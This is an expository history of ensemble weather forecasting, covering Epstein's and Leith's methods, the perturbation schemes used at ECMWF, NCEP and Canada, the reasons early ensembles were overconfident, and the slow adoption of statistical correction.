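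Meteorologists could also read the two-week limit as good news, because it implied that single forecasts might be useful up to ten days ahead. Tim Palmer, who later led the team that built ECMWF's ensemble, says in *The ECMWF ensemble prediction system* that this was the scientific basis for setting up ECMWF in the 1970s. He had to argue against the idea that single forecasts were good enough within that limit.

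### Forecasting the mean and the variance

In *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969), Edward Epstein, who had worked on the rain probabilities of the 1960s, suggested a way to forecast uncertainty. He started from a probability distribution of possible states and calculated how it would change. The Liouville equation describes this change exactly, treating probability as a fluid that flows through the possible states without being gained or lost. But for a model with a million variables, the distribution is a function of a million variables, far too large for any computer. Epstein therefore followed only the means, variances and covariances, which measure how much errors in different variables vary together.

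The equation $dx/dt = -x^2$ shows how the method works and where it runs into trouble. Let m be the mean of x and v its variance. The average of $x^2$ is $m^2 + v$, so averaging both sides gives

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -(m^2 + v)$$

A single forecast that starts from the mean leaves out v, so it drifts from the true mean. Suppose x is equally likely to start at 0.5 or 1.5. Ehrendorfer's *The Liouville Equation in Atmospheric Predictability* gives the exact solution as $x_0/(1 + t x_0)$, so at time 1 x is either 0.33 or 0.60, with an average of 0.47. A single forecast from the starting mean of 1 gives 0.50.

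To use the equation for m, the forecaster needs v at later times as well. A similar calculation gives

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -4mv - 2s$$

where s is the average of $(x-m)^3$, the third moment, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. The equation for s is

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -6ms - 3k + 3v^2$$

where k is the average of $(x-m)^4$. The equation for k needs the fifth moment, and so on without end, because the squared term in the original equation always brings in the next power. Meteorologists call this the closure problem. The only way out is to end the chain with an assumption, and a later study, *Application of Stochastic Dynamic Prediction to Real Data* (1977), did so by discarding the third moments.

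Discarding them is reasonable while the distribution stays roughly symmetrical, but the distribution may become lopsided. Ehrendorfer gives the example of the equation $dx/dt = x - x^3$, which moves every positive value of x towards 1 and every negative value towards −1. A bell-shaped distribution that starts with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 splits into two peaks, with about 84% of the probability near 1 and 16% near −1. The mean is then about 0.68, a value that x almost never takes.

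Tribbia thinks closure was a smaller problem than the amount of computation. For a model with N variables, Epstein's method has to forecast N means, N variances and N(N − 1)/2 covariances. That is nine numbers for three variables, 36,855 for one value at each of ENIAC's 270 grid points, and about 500 billion for a million variables. Nearly thirty years after Epstein proposed the method, Du (1997) still considered it impractical for all but very small models.

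Epstein tested the method on a small set of equations and got significantly smaller mean squared errors than single forecasts did. He also drew starting points at random according to their probability, ran an ordinary forecast from each, and calculated the mean and variance of the results, but only to check his moment equations. Wilks was surprised, on rereading the paper, to find that weather centres today use essentially this procedure.

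### Leith's random sample

In 1974 the American physicist Cecil Leith proposed using a modest random sample as the forecasting method itself. An ensemble of M members takes M times as much computation as one forecast from the same model, however many variables the model has. It needs no closure assumption, because every member follows the full equations. If the distribution splits in two, the ensemble can have members in both parts.

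Leith then had to show that a small sample would be good enough. For a perfect ensemble, the answer comes from the factor of 1 + 1/M used earlier to compare error with spread, which is easy to derive. Let the members and the real weather y be independent draws from one distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $\bar{x}$ is the average of the M members, its error is

$$\bar{x} - y = (\bar{x} - \mu) - (y - \mu)$$

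The two brackets are independent and each averages zero, so the expected squared error is the sum of their variances:

$$E(\bar{x} - y)^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{M} + \sigma^2 = \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)\sigma^2$$

A single member has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$. Averaging ten members reduces this by 45%, to $1.1\sigma^2$. Even an infinite ensemble could not reduce it below $\sigma^2$, so ten members give 90% of the possible improvement. Buizza (2018), in *Introduction to the special issue on "25 years of ensemble forecasting"*, cites Leith for the rule that a good ensemble mean needs at least about ten members.

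The comparison with $2\sigma^2$ overstates the benefit of averaging at short range. A weather centre starts its single forecast from its best estimate of the atmosphere, which is near the middle of the distribution, whereas an ensemble member starts from a random point in it. While errors are small enough to grow almost linearly, the single forecast stays near the middle, so averaging improves on it only a little. Averaging helps more later, when the errors are larger.

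Estimating a probability takes more ensemble members than estimating the mean. If the true chance of a storm is 10%, the fraction of $M$ members that predict one has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / M}$, which is 9.5 percentage points with ten members and 4.2 with fifty. Palmer says that at least thirty members are needed to avoid large sampling errors, especially for extreme events.

Leith also applied a linear regression to the ensemble's output to get the final forecast, which moved towards the climatological average as forecast skill declined. Like MOS, this method statistically corrected numerical forecasts, and he proposed it eighteen years before the first operational ensembles.

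ECMWF began operational forecasting in 1979 and held a workshop on probabilistic methods that October, where Leith presented related work in *Monte Carlo estimation of local initial error growth* (1979). In the same year, ECMWF's Tony Hollingsworth tried random sampling on a real forecast model. He added random perturbations to the starting state, about as large as its estimated errors, and expected them to grow, but the model smoothed them away. Random differences between neighbouring grid points don't resemble weather systems, and forecast models contain diffusion terms that damp such small-scale noise. Stefano Tibaldi, then at ECMWF, recalls in the article by Barkmeijer and colleagues that the idea lay more or less dormant there until about 1986.

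### Old forecasts and forecasts of skill

Hoffman and Kalnay (1983), in *Lagged average forecasting, an alternative to Monte Carlo forecasting*, found a way to get an ensemble with almost no extra computation. A weather centre that forecasts every day already has several forecasts for Friday, made today, yesterday and the day before. They differ because each started from a different day's observations. Hoffman and Kalnay treated these forecasts as the members of an ensemble.

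They tested the idea with a simplified model, using a more complete version to stand in for nature. Both the lagged ensemble and a random one did better than a single forecast, mainly because averaging moved the forecasts towards the climatological mean. A regression that gave each member its own weight improved the lagged ensemble further and made it the best method in the test. An ensemble's spread also predicted well when its forecasts would lose their skill.

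The UK Met Office began using a lagged ensemble in November 1985. Palmer, who worked on it, believes it was the first real-time system in the world to draw probabilities from an ensemble of numerical forecasts. Customers such as utility companies bought its 30-day forecasts for ten districts of the United Kingdom. The staff ran seven forecasts from starting times 12 hours apart, sorted the results into groups of similar weather patterns, and derived probabilities from the groups. They could do this easily because the branch already made monthly forecasts by statistical methods that gave probabilities, and they combined the ensemble with these.

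Lagging, which combines forecasts started at different times, suited monthly forecasts because a three-day-old starting state is nearly as good as a new one at that range. It was much less useful for medium-range forecasts. With runs every 12 hours, the oldest of thirty members would have started 14½ days before the newest, so its forecast for next week would be worthless.

In 1986 a group of Dutch meteorologists led by Henk Tennekes argued at an ECMWF workshop that "no forecast is complete without a forecast of forecast skill". Anders Persson, writing in the Spanish magazine Tiempo y Clima (2014), quotes their complaint that customers kept finding that a medium-range forecast contradicted the one from the day before. The group asked whether meteorologists wanted the public to become as cynical about weather forecasts as many of them were about economic ones. Tibaldi remembers Tennekes pressing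 the point so hard on ECMWF's Scientific Advisory Committee that the centre's managers started work on it.

Researchers at first tried to predict whether the latest single forecast would be good or bad. Palmer and Tibaldi used regression to relate the size of past forecast errors to large-scale patterns in the forecast flow. One pattern over the Pacific and North America predicted errors in that region well, but this had little practical value for ECMWF's European users.

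Persson argues in Tiempo y Clima that researchers had posed the problem wrongly, because the spread of a set of forecasts relates to the error of their mean. In the notation used for Leith's result, a particular forecast x has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2 + (x - \mu)^2$. The spread estimates $\sigma^2$, but the second term depends on how far that forecast lies from the mean $\mu$.

Even if we know $\sigma$ exactly, we can predict the size of the error on a particular day only roughly. In the frost example, the errors had a standard deviation of 2 degrees on settled nights and 4 degrees on unsettled ones. If we pick one night of each kind, the settled night will have the larger error about 30% of the time. Anyone who judged a skill forecast by individual days could easily conclude that it didn't work.

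Palmer had a more practical objection. In October 1987 forecasters failed to predict a storm that brought hurricane-force gusts to southern England. Knowing that their forecast of fairly quiet weather was unreliable would not have given them a reason to expect a storm, but some members of an ensemble might have contained one.

### Three ways to choose the starting states

By the end of the 1980s, ECMWF had decided to try to build a proper ensemble. The US National Meteorological Center was experimenting with both lagged and random ensembles. Kalnay and Toth (1991) reported on these experiments in *Lagged average forecasts and Monte Carlo experimental forecasts at NMC*, a year before ensemble forecasting became routine. Both centers still needed to solve Hollingsworth's problem of finding perturbations that the model would not smooth away.

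ECMWF produced its first operational ensemble on November 24, 1992. It had 33 members, ran on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays, and extended ten days ahead. The American centre launched its own that December. Canada followed in about 1996, though accounts differ. Buizza gives both 1995 and 1996, and a table by meteorologists from all three centres lists February 1998. Each centre chose its starting states differently.

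The American centre used bred vectors, which Zoltan Toth and Eugenia Kalnay developed. They added a small perturbation to the starting state and ran two short forecasts, one with it and one without. They scaled the final difference between the forecasts down to the size of the original perturbation, added it to the next starting state, and kept repeating the cycle. Perturbations that the model damps soon disappear, leaving mainly those that grow.

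A toy example shows what breeding finds. Suppose all errors are mixtures of two patterns, P and Q. In one day, one unit of P becomes 1.2 units of P, while one unit of Q becomes 3 units of P and 0.5 units of Q. An error that starts with one unit of each becomes 4.2 units of P and 0.5 of Q after one day, and 6.54 units of P and 0.25 of Q after two. Rescaling changes the error's size but not its proportions, so the bred vector soon consists almost entirely of P, which grows by 20% a day.

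Breeding imitates how errors build up in practice. A weather centre estimates the present state of the atmosphere by correcting a short forecast with new observations, which is called data assimilation. Errors that grow in the forecast therefore partly remain in the next estimate. Bred vectors sample these growing errors, but they leave out errors that are not growing and may miss some that are about to grow. Palmer adds that breeding shrinks the whole perturbation by the same factor, whereas real observations strongly reduce large-scale errors and hardly affect those smaller than the gaps between stations.

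ECMWF looked instead for the perturbations that would grow most over the next two days. If e is a small starting error and the matrix A turns it into the error two days later, the aim is to find the e that maximizes

$$\frac{|Ae|}{|e|}$$

The solution is the leading singular vector, which is the eigenvector of $A^{T}A$ with the largest eigenvalue. Further singular vectors give the next-fastest growth in independent directions. In the toy example, over one day instead of two, the leading singular vector is 0.36 of P plus 0.93 of Q. It grows to 3.26 times its size, while the bred vector grows to 1.2 times. Breeding would not find it, because Q fades out within a few cycles.

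Lorenz had used singular vectors in meteorology in 1965, but computing them for a full forecast model required an adjoint model as well as a fast computer. An adjoint model is a companion program that traces the sensitivity of a forecast backwards in time, and it is needed to multiply by $A^T$. ECMWF was still writing one for a new data assimilation system, so its first experiments used singular vectors from a much simpler three-level model. According to Palmer, no other forecasting centre had an adjoint model at the time.

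Singular vectors sample the errors that could most degrade the forecast, whether or not those errors are likely to be present. They leave out slower-growing errors, and the calculation assumes that growth is linear, which holds only while errors are small. The vectors also depend on how one measures the size of an error, for which ECMWF used energy. Supporters of breeding saw this dependence as a weakness, but Palmer thought it an advantage, since one can choose a measure that reflects the likely errors in the starting state.

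Canada's meteorologists added random errors to each observation, as large as its instrument's known uncertainty, and fed each altered set into a separate run of the data assimilation system. Each run produced a slightly different estimate of the atmosphere, which became the starting state for one ensemble member. They also used different versions of the forecast model, so theirs was the first operational ensemble to represent errors in the model as well as in the starting state. ECMWF's ensemble did not represent model errors until 1999.

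Perturbing the observations can produce every kind of error, growing or not, in realistic amounts. In the toy example, the members would contain P and Q in the same proportions as the real errors. *Intercomparison of the Canadian, ECMWF, and NCEP Ensemble Forecast Systems*, by Toth, Buizza and colleagues, points out that a real model has an enormous number of patterns that do not grow, and that a handful of members can sample them only poorly. Yet these patterns appear in the perturbations at full strength. Maintaining several versions of the model was also very difficult.

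Toth and his co-authors compared forecasts from the three ensembles for May to July 2002, using ten members from each. ECMWF's did best overall. The American ensemble was very good for the first three days, and the Canadian one overtook it after day six. The comparison does not settle which perturbations are best, because ECMWF also had the best single forecast, and the authors could not separate the effect of its model from that of its singular vectors.

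### Computing power or lack of interest?

Limited computing power is probably enough to explain the delay in the early decades. At ENIAC's speed, a ten-member forecast for the next day would have taken ten days. Lewis (2014), in *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction*, notes that Epstein did his work long before computers could produce ensemble forecasts. According to Tibaldi, large numerical experiments became possible in the second half of the 1980s.

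By then, however, the computing an ensemble needed depended partly on how much detail a centre was willing to give up. If the grid points are twice as far apart in both horizontal directions, the model has a quarter as many of them and can take time steps twice as long, so a forecast needs about an eighth of the computing. A centre could run about eight coarse members with the computing needed for one detailed forecast. In the 1950s this would have ruined a forecast whose grid points were already 700 km apart, but by the 1980s it was practical. ECMWF used a coarser version of its model for the members when it launched its ensemble.

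Many at ECMWF preferred to use the computing time for a better single forecast. Palmer recalls them arguing that the medium range lay within the two-week limit of predictability, so a good enough model would eventually eliminate the occasional bad failure. In his view, a better model could not do this, because on some days even tiny errors in the starting conditions grow explosively. Some at ECMWF also doubted that anyone could use a probabilistic system. The dispute intensified after the launch, when it was clear that the ensemble would need a lot of computing time.

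Lagged ensembles are the best evidence that limited computing power was not the only obstacle. They reused forecasts that centres had already made, and the Met Office had one for monthly forecasts seven years before any centre had an operational medium-range ensemble. ECMWF was already interested in 1979, when it held its workshop and made its first trial. But the trial failed because it lacked good perturbations, which a faster computer would not have supplied, and nobody there returned to the problem for several years.

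A shortage of computing power therefore explains most of the delay up to the late 1970s. After that, the lack of a good way to perturb the starting state and the preference for single forecasts seem to have mattered at least as much. The division between monthly and shorter forecasts was so strong that even Palmer, who worked on monthly prediction, did not think of using ensembles for shorter ranges until the mid-1980s. He describes the realization as a eureka moment, although he finds the idea obvious in hindsight.

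## Why were the ensembles' probabilities too confident?

The forecasts in each early operational ensemble were too similar. They started from different states, but most ensembles used a single model on a single coarse grid, so their forecasts shared many errors. The weather therefore fell outside the range of the forecasts more often than it should have.

### How much spread an ensemble needs

In a calibrated ensemble of M members, the squared error of the mean should on average equal the ensemble variance times 1 + 1/M. Researchers often check this spread-error condition as a ratio:

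$$\text{ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\;\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean}}$$

*GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learning ensemble from Google DeepMind, uses this form. The ratio should be near 1, and a ratio below 1 suggests that the ensemble is underdispersed. If ten members have a typical spread of 2 degrees and their mean has a typical error of 3 degrees, the ratio is 0.70.

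An ensemble's spread needs to match its error only on average. Grimit notes that even for a perfect ensemble, the correlation between the spread and the size of the error from case to case cannot exceed $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, and is usually much lower. If the standard deviation is 2 degrees on half of all nights and 4 on the other half, the correlation is only 0.39. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence against an ensemble, but an average error well above the average spread is a fault, unless errors in the observations cause it.

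Suppose an ensemble forecasts a low of 4 degrees Celsius with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, but the true standard deviation is 4. Assume normal distributions and no bias. The ensemble's 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 7.3 degrees. It extends 3.3 degrees to each side of the forecast, which is only 0.82 of the true standard deviation, so it contains the observed temperature 59% of the time. The ensemble also puts the chance of frost at 2.3%, but the true chance is 15.9%. A fruit grower who relied on such forecasts would get frost about seven times as often as expected.

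### Evidence from American and European ensembles

Hamill and Colucci (1997), in *Verification of Eta-RSM Short-Range Ensemble Forecasts*, tested a prototype short-range ensemble at the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), the successor to the National Meteorological Center. It had 15 members, ten from the Eta model with an 80 km grid and five from a regional spectral model. The test covered 15 days between September 1995 and January 1996.

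Hamill and Colucci found that the ensemble's rank histogram was not flat. They attributed this largely to faults in the models and the starting states, rather than in the data used to check the forecasts. For conditions in the middle of the atmosphere, but not for precipitation, the unevenness varied with the strength of the horizontal temperature contrasts that feed storms.

The members also had unequal errors, which violates the rank histogram's assumption that members are interchangeable. Some started from bred states and others from the centre's various estimates of the atmosphere, and the two models' bred members differed in accuracy. Fifteen days is also a small sample, so the test is better evidence of a fault in the ensemble than of the fault's size. The ensemble was still useful, because its mean was at least about as accurate as a single forecast on a 29 km grid that needed about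 as much computing.

There is more evidence for the global ensembles. The fullest account of the comparison for May to July 2002 is *A Comparison of the ECMWF, MSC, and NCEP Global Ensemble Prediction Systems* (2005), by Buizza, Houtekamer and colleagues. They examined forecasts of the 500 hPa height between 20 and 80 degrees north. This is the altitude at which the pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up, and forecasters use it to follow large weather systems.

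In all three ensembles the error generally grew faster than the spread. The Canadian and American centres had partly compensated for this by making their initial perturbations larger than the estimated errors in the starting state. The Canadian centre multiplied its perturbations by 1.8. Both ensembles therefore had too much spread at first, about the right amount around days two and three, and too little after that. ECMWF's initial perturbations were about half as large, but its spread grew fastest and came closest to matching the error at longer ranges.

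The ranking changed when Buizza and colleagues counted how often the verifying value fell outside the ensemble and subtracted the number expected by chance. The Canadian ensemble did best on this measure. ECMWF had too many outliers in the first days, even though its average spread on day one looked adequate. They explain that too little spread in some places can offset too much in others in a hemispheric average. On their maps for one day in May 2002, ECMWF's initial spread was almost zero south of 30 degrees north, because its method perturbed the tropics only near tropical cyclones. The calibration term of the Brier score ranked ECMWF last at short range, as the outlier count did, and first at long range, as the spread did.

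They concluded overall that none of the three ensembles had enough spread to capture reality systematically. The test was fairly lenient, because it compared each centre's forecasts with that centre's own estimate of the atmosphere, which partly depends on the same model and so shares some of its errors. The 500 hPa height is also smooth and far from the ground, which makes it easier to forecast than the temperature in a particular town. However, the test covered only one season and used only ten of ECMWF's fifty perturbed members.

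### Starting states and shared model errors

The ensembles had too little spread partly because their perturbations did not represent the actual errors in the starting states. In May 2002 the initial spread was greatest over the Atlantic in the European ensemble, over the Arctic in the Canadian one and over the Pacific in the American one. Two days into the forecasts, the spread looked much more alike in all three, because any perturbations tend to turn into the patterns that the atmosphere amplifies.

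Buizza and colleagues also measured how much of the actual forecast error the best possible combination of each ensemble's perturbations could reproduce. Over North America and Europe, 12 to 24 hours ahead, the American perturbations could account for about 38–53% of the error variance, and the other two sets for about 25–40%. Even with weights chosen in hindsight, around half or more of the early error lay in patterns that the ten members did not contain.

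The models made this worse by damping small disturbances, as they had in Hollingsworth's 1979 trial. Palmer says the resulting lack of spread "has dogged ensemble forecasting ever since".

A second cause was error in the model. A model cannot represent things much smaller than the distance between its grid points, such as individual thunderclouds, so it uses formulas called parametrizations to estimate their combined effect from the values at the grid points. In the first European and American ensembles, every member used the same formulas. If the formulas produced too little rain in a certain kind of weather, all the members would be too dry together, and their agreement would make the forecast seem more certain than it was.

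We can add this shared error to the spread-error condition. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the members, and suppose that the shared error averages zero over many days, has variance $\tau^2$ and is independent of everything else. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is then

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)\sigma^2 + \tau^2$$

The spread measures only $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are both 2 degrees, the ensemble variance is 4, but the expected squared error is 8.4 with ten members and 8.1 with fifty. Adding members hardly helps because every member has the shared error. In the frost forecast above, the true standard deviation is twice the ensemble's, so the variance of the shared error is three times that of the members.

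Palmer reports that the spread of ECMWF's early ensemble was somewhat too small by day seven outside the tropics and much too small by day three within them. Larger initial perturbations could have corrected the spread at day seven, but they would have made it too large in the first days. He took this as a sign that the ensemble needed a separate representation of model error. *Calibrated Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasts Based On the MRF Ensemble* attributes the disappointing rain probabilities from the American medium-range ensemble to an imperfect model and poor initial perturbations.

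### Why the problem is worst near the ground

People need forecasts of frost, rain and gusts where they live, but this weather depends on local details that a global model lacks. *Rank Histograms and Correlations* examined temperature and wind speed forecasts for 90 stations across the United States and found them generally unreliable, even after allowing for correlations between days and between ensemble members.

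Much of the overconfidence comes from local bias. A model with a coarse grid smooths out the terrain, so a station in a valley may lie 300 metres below the model's ground. Air usually cools with height by about 6.5 degrees per kilometre, so the forecast for the station tends to be about 2 degrees too cold. On a clear, calm night, however, cold air collects in the valley and the same forecast may be too warm. Every ensemble member uses the same terrain, so they all share these errors.

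Hamill (2011), in *Addressing model uncertainty through statistical post-processing using reforecasts*, describes a day of heavy rain in northern California around New Year 1997, when more rain fell on the Coast Range and the Sierra Nevada than in the Sacramento Valley between them. The ensemble-mean forecast, from a model with grid points about 250 km apart, contained none of this detail. Biases can also depend on the season. Hamill shows that a river model for the Verzasca basin in southern Switzerland produced far too much runoff in May and June when it used forecast instead of observed weather.

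Even an unbiased forecast for a grid box may be a poor forecast for a point inside it. Suppose showers drop 10 mm of rain on a fifth of a box and leave the rest dry, so that the average over the box is 2 mm. If all 50 members correctly predict that average, counting members gives a 100% chance of more than 1 mm and a 0% chance of more than 5 mm. But for a rain gauge at a random place in the box, the chance is 20% in both cases. Temperature and wind also vary within a box, though usually less abruptly than showers do.

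The state of the ground is another source of error. Soil moisture and snow cover strongly affect the temperature of the air just above them, and Buizza and colleagues list both among the things models describe imperfectly. An ensemble that perturbs only the atmosphere gives every member the same soil moisture and snow cover. If the real soil is drier than the model's, all the members may forecast too cool an afternoon. The ground has much less direct influence 5.5 km up, so an ensemble can have nearly the right spread there and far too little at the surface.

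### Too few members

A small ensemble gives overconfident probabilities even if its average spread is exactly right. Suppose that the true chance of rain varies from day to day and that every value from 0% to 100% is equally common. If k of M members have rain, and the members are perfect random draws, it will rain in a fraction

$$\frac{k+1}{M+2}$$

of such cases. When none of ten members has rain, it rains 8.3% of the time, and when all ten have it, it rains 91.7% of the time. With fifty members the figures are 1.9% and 98.1%. The members have no fault in this example, and the overconfidence comes entirely from treating a small sample as if it were the whole distribution.

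Small ensembles also make overconfidence harder to diagnose. One common test groups forecasts by their variance and checks whether a graph of squared error against variance has a slope of 1. But a variance calculated from a few members is a rough estimate, and a very large value is often partly due to chance. For the nights with standard deviations of 2 and 4 degrees, a perfect ensemble with normally distributed members has an expected slope of 0.54 with ten members and 0.87 with fifty. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) found this effect in ECMWF forecasts for several weeks ahead. The slopes differed from 1 even in experiments that excluded model error, and over about 85% of the area they were consistent with the effect of ensemble size alone.

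### Other reasons for a U-shaped histogram

Errors in the observations made early ensembles seem more overconfident than they were. Measurements from thermometers, rain gauges and weather balloons contain errors, which scatter the observations more widely than the weather itself. By the early 2000s, ECMWF's one-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height were about as accurate as the balloon measurements that researchers might use to check them. If the forecast and measurement errors are independent and equally large, the apparent error of a large, perfect ensemble is $\sqrt{2}$ times its true error, so its spread looks almost 30% too small.

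*Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) describes the usual correction, which is to subtract the variance of the observation errors from the mean squared error before comparing it with the spread. It adds that the comparison indicates a lack of spread only if bias contributes very little to the error. Researchers can remove the bias first, but they have to estimate it from a limited number of past cases. *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) shows that subtracting this estimate systematically changes the ratio of spread to error, even for a perfectly reliable ensemble.

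Hamm and Elmore (2004), in *A validation of the NCEP SREF*, separated bias and observation error. They compared the US short-range ensemble, by then operational with 15 members, with balloon soundings from nine American sites between May 1 and July 19, 2003. The raw forecasts appeared severely biased or underdispersed, depending on the variable, height and place. After a correction based on recent errors, the combined histograms were U-shaped. When they also allowed for errors in the observations, the histograms often became flat, and a few indicated too much spread.

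This does not contradict Hamill and Colucci, who had studied an earlier version and blamed the models and starting states, because a bias is a fault in the model. But it suggests that the shortage of spread was sometimes smaller than the raw histograms implied, at least above the ground. When probabilities are calculated by counting members, a bias makes them wrong just as a lack of spread does. An error in the observations only makes the forecast look worse than it is.

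A bias that changes with the weather is harder to recognize. Hamill calls this conditional bias in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, and shows that it can produce a U-shaped rank histogram. Suppose an ensemble has the correct standard deviation of 2 degrees, but is 2 degrees too warm on clear nights and 2 degrees too cold on cloudy ones. If the two kinds of night are equally common, the average bias is zero, but the observation falls outside the 90% interval on 26% of nights instead of 10%. A forecaster who blamed the spread could widen all the forecasts until they were calibrated on average. Correcting the two biases would be better, because it would calibrate the forecasts without making them less sharp.

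A flat histogram can also be misleading, because errors that produce a hump can cancel out errors that produce a U. The forecaster who chooses at random among three faulty forecasts gets a flat histogram because the forecast that is too wide overfills the middle bins and the other two overfill the ends.

Hamill adds that an ensemble may have the right variance at each place but the wrong relationship between places. Suppose the temperatures at two stations each have a variance of 4 and the correlation between them is 0.8, but in the ensemble they are independent. Each station's histogram will be flat. But the average of the two temperatures has a true variance of 3.6 and an ensemble variance of only 2, so its histogram will be U-shaped. The same kind of error matters a great deal for river flow, which depends on the total rain over a basin.

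He also cautions against treating neighbouring places and successive days as independent cases in a statistical test. Data from ten thousand grid points on 15 days still cover only 15 days' weather.

### Physical remedies and what they gained

ECMWF's main remedy for model error was to perturb the model at random while it ran, which meteorologists call stochastic physics. Buizza and colleagues date its introduction to October 1998, though other accounts give 1999. At each step, the parametrizations calculate how much unresolved processes such as convection and turbulence should change the temperature, wind and humidity. The scheme adds up these changes and increases or reduces the total by a random percentage. If the total is a warming of 1 degree per hour and the random number is +20%, the model warms the air by 1.2 degrees per hour. The original scheme used the same random number throughout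 a box 10 degrees wide and for six hours, because if numbers had been drawn separately for each point and step, their effects would largely have cancelled out.

The Met Office was trying a different approach at the time for its climate ensembles, varying the constants in the formulas. Palmer rejected this because the formulas were rough approximations. He had helped write one for the drag that mountains exert on the air, based on a very simple theory of waves, and he thought that varying its constants would greatly understate its uncertainty. His colleague Martin Miller also objected, because convection, cloud, radiation and turbulence have to stay in balance, and changing one without the others would upset that balance. Multiplying their total by a single factor avoids this.

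The first version increased the spread of ECMWF's ensemble by about 6% at day seven, a useful but modest gain. If an ensemble had half the spread it needed, a 6% increase would raise the coverage of its 90% interval from 59% to 62%. The benefit was much greater in the tropics, where Palmer reports that the method improved probability scores by about four days, so a forecast for day eight could score as well as one for day four had before.

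In 2005, Buizza and colleagues asked whether the extra spread from such schemes follows real day-to-day changes in model error, or only improves average reliability, which statistical correction could do equally well. They left the question open. If the schemes only improve average reliability, a weather centre could get the same benefit from statistical correction with far fewer resources.

Another remedy is to combine several models. In the earlier example, where $\sigma$ and $\tau$ were both 2 degrees, a large single-model ensemble has a variance of 4 and an expected squared error of about 8. Suppose half its members come from a second, equally good model whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. The differences between the models then raise the average variance to 6. The models' errors also partly cancel in the mean, which lowers the expected squared error to 6, so the spread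 matches the error. Combining real models helps less because they use similar formulas and grids, and so have some of the same errors.

The Canadian centre added a second model in August 1999, which doubled its ensemble to 16 members. Buizza and colleagues report better rank histograms for the 500 hPa height and a closer relationship between spread and skill. A trial in the United States in May 1998 combined 25 members from four regional models, which had grid points about 30 km apart and forecast up to 36 hours ahead. Hou, Kalnay and Drogemeier (1999), in *Objective Verification of the SAMEX '98 Ensemble Forecasts*, judged the combination close to optimal and found that varying the models' physics was important, but the full set of 25 forecasts was available on only eight days.

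These combinations had more members as well as more models, but Hamill describes a comparison that separates the two effects, using forecasts of rain over the United States from July to October 2010. Twenty members drawn equally from four centres were about as skilful as all eighty together, and more skilful than twenty from any one centre, so the gain came from using different models.

Better sampling of errors in the starting state also helped. In January 2005 the Canadian Meteorological Centre (2005) became the first to use an ensemble Kalman filter operationally for the atmosphere. This method runs many short forecasts and uses their differences to estimate how uncertain the model's state is at each place. Where the forecasts differ widely, the filter gives new observations more weight. It then produces a corrected set of states from which the next forecasts can start, so the sampled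 errors depend on both the current weather and the available observations.

ECMWF later added perturbations from an ensemble of data assimilations to its singular vectors. Palmer's figures from 2017 show that the ensemble's spread then closely matched its error for the 500 hPa height. With the newer perturbations alone, the spread would have been much too small. He suspects singular vectors capture a kind of rapid error growth that the data assimilations miss.

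Larger ensembles mainly reduce sampling error. ECMWF went from 33 members to 51 in 1996. Buizza and colleagues cite an experiment with ECMWF's older system in which 32 members could forecast probabilities about 12 hours further ahead than 8 members with the same skill, and the ensemble mean about 6 hours further ahead. But extra members of the same kind don't increase the average variance, so they can't correct a lack of spread.

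A centre can also use its computing power for a finer grid. Clark and co-authors (2009) compared a larger ensemble that parametrized convection with a smaller one whose grid was fine enough to simulate storms directly. In the cases they studied, the finer grid improved skill more than having fewer members reduced it. But a finer grid did not guarantee enough spread. Palmer cites a 2016 test of an ensemble of high-resolution regional models in which one-day forecasts of heavy showers were still very underdispersed when compared with radar observations.

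All these remedies change the forecasts for grid boxes, but none accounts for the difference between a box's average and the conditions at a station inside it. Suppose the remedies work, and the ensemble's standard deviation of 1.5 degrees for a box's average temperature is exactly right. If the station's temperature differs from the box average by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the total uncertainty at the station is $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 2^2} = 2.5$ degrees. The ensemble's 90% interval will then contain the station's temperature only 68% of the time.

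Larger perturbations could add the missing spread at that station, but they would create too much spread for the box and for a station on a flat plain, where temperatures vary less. They also wouldn't correct the forecast for a valley that is regularly colder than the model's smooth hillside. A finer grid reduces the mismatch, but even a box 1 km wide can contain both a hilltop and a frost hollow. Forecasters need past forecasts and observations for a station to learn how it differs from its box, and MOS had been using these since 1968.

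## Why did weather centres not correct the probabilities sooner?

When the first medium-range ensembles became operational in 1992, the US weather service had been correcting numerical forecasts with MOS for 24 years. Yet in 2014 ECMWF still issued most of its medium-range probabilities uncorrected. People who worked in forecasting have blamed rivalry between modellers and statisticians, constant changes to the models, weak demand for probabilities, and meteorologists' poor training in statistics. The best-supported reasons are that the centres gave priority to the single forecast and that they kept changing the models, whose errors had to be estimated before they could be corrected. Doubts about whether the public understands probabilities explain much less of the delay.

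### Rivalry at the European centre

Anders Persson, a Swedish forecaster, came to ECMWF as a consultant in 1983. In Tiempo y Clima he recalls "a great animosity" there towards statistical correction, particularly MOS. He thinks the modellers probably saw MOS as a competitor, because it improved the forecasts as much as about ten years of model development did. MOS also interfered with their work, because it needs a long archive of forecasts from one model. Its developers therefore wanted the modellers to stop changing the model, or at least to keep an old version running.

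The ten-year figure is plausible. Persson and Riddaway (2011), in *Increasing trust in medium-range weather forecasts*, put the improvement in ECMWF's single forecast at about a day per decade, so ten years of development would add about one day of forecast range. Gneiting cites ECMWF studies from 2008 in which statistical correction of the ensemble added two to four days for surface temperature, and two days or more for the probability of rain. These gains suggest that correction had a lot to offer, although they don't directly test Persson's figure, because the 2008 studies corrected probabilities and used newer methods.

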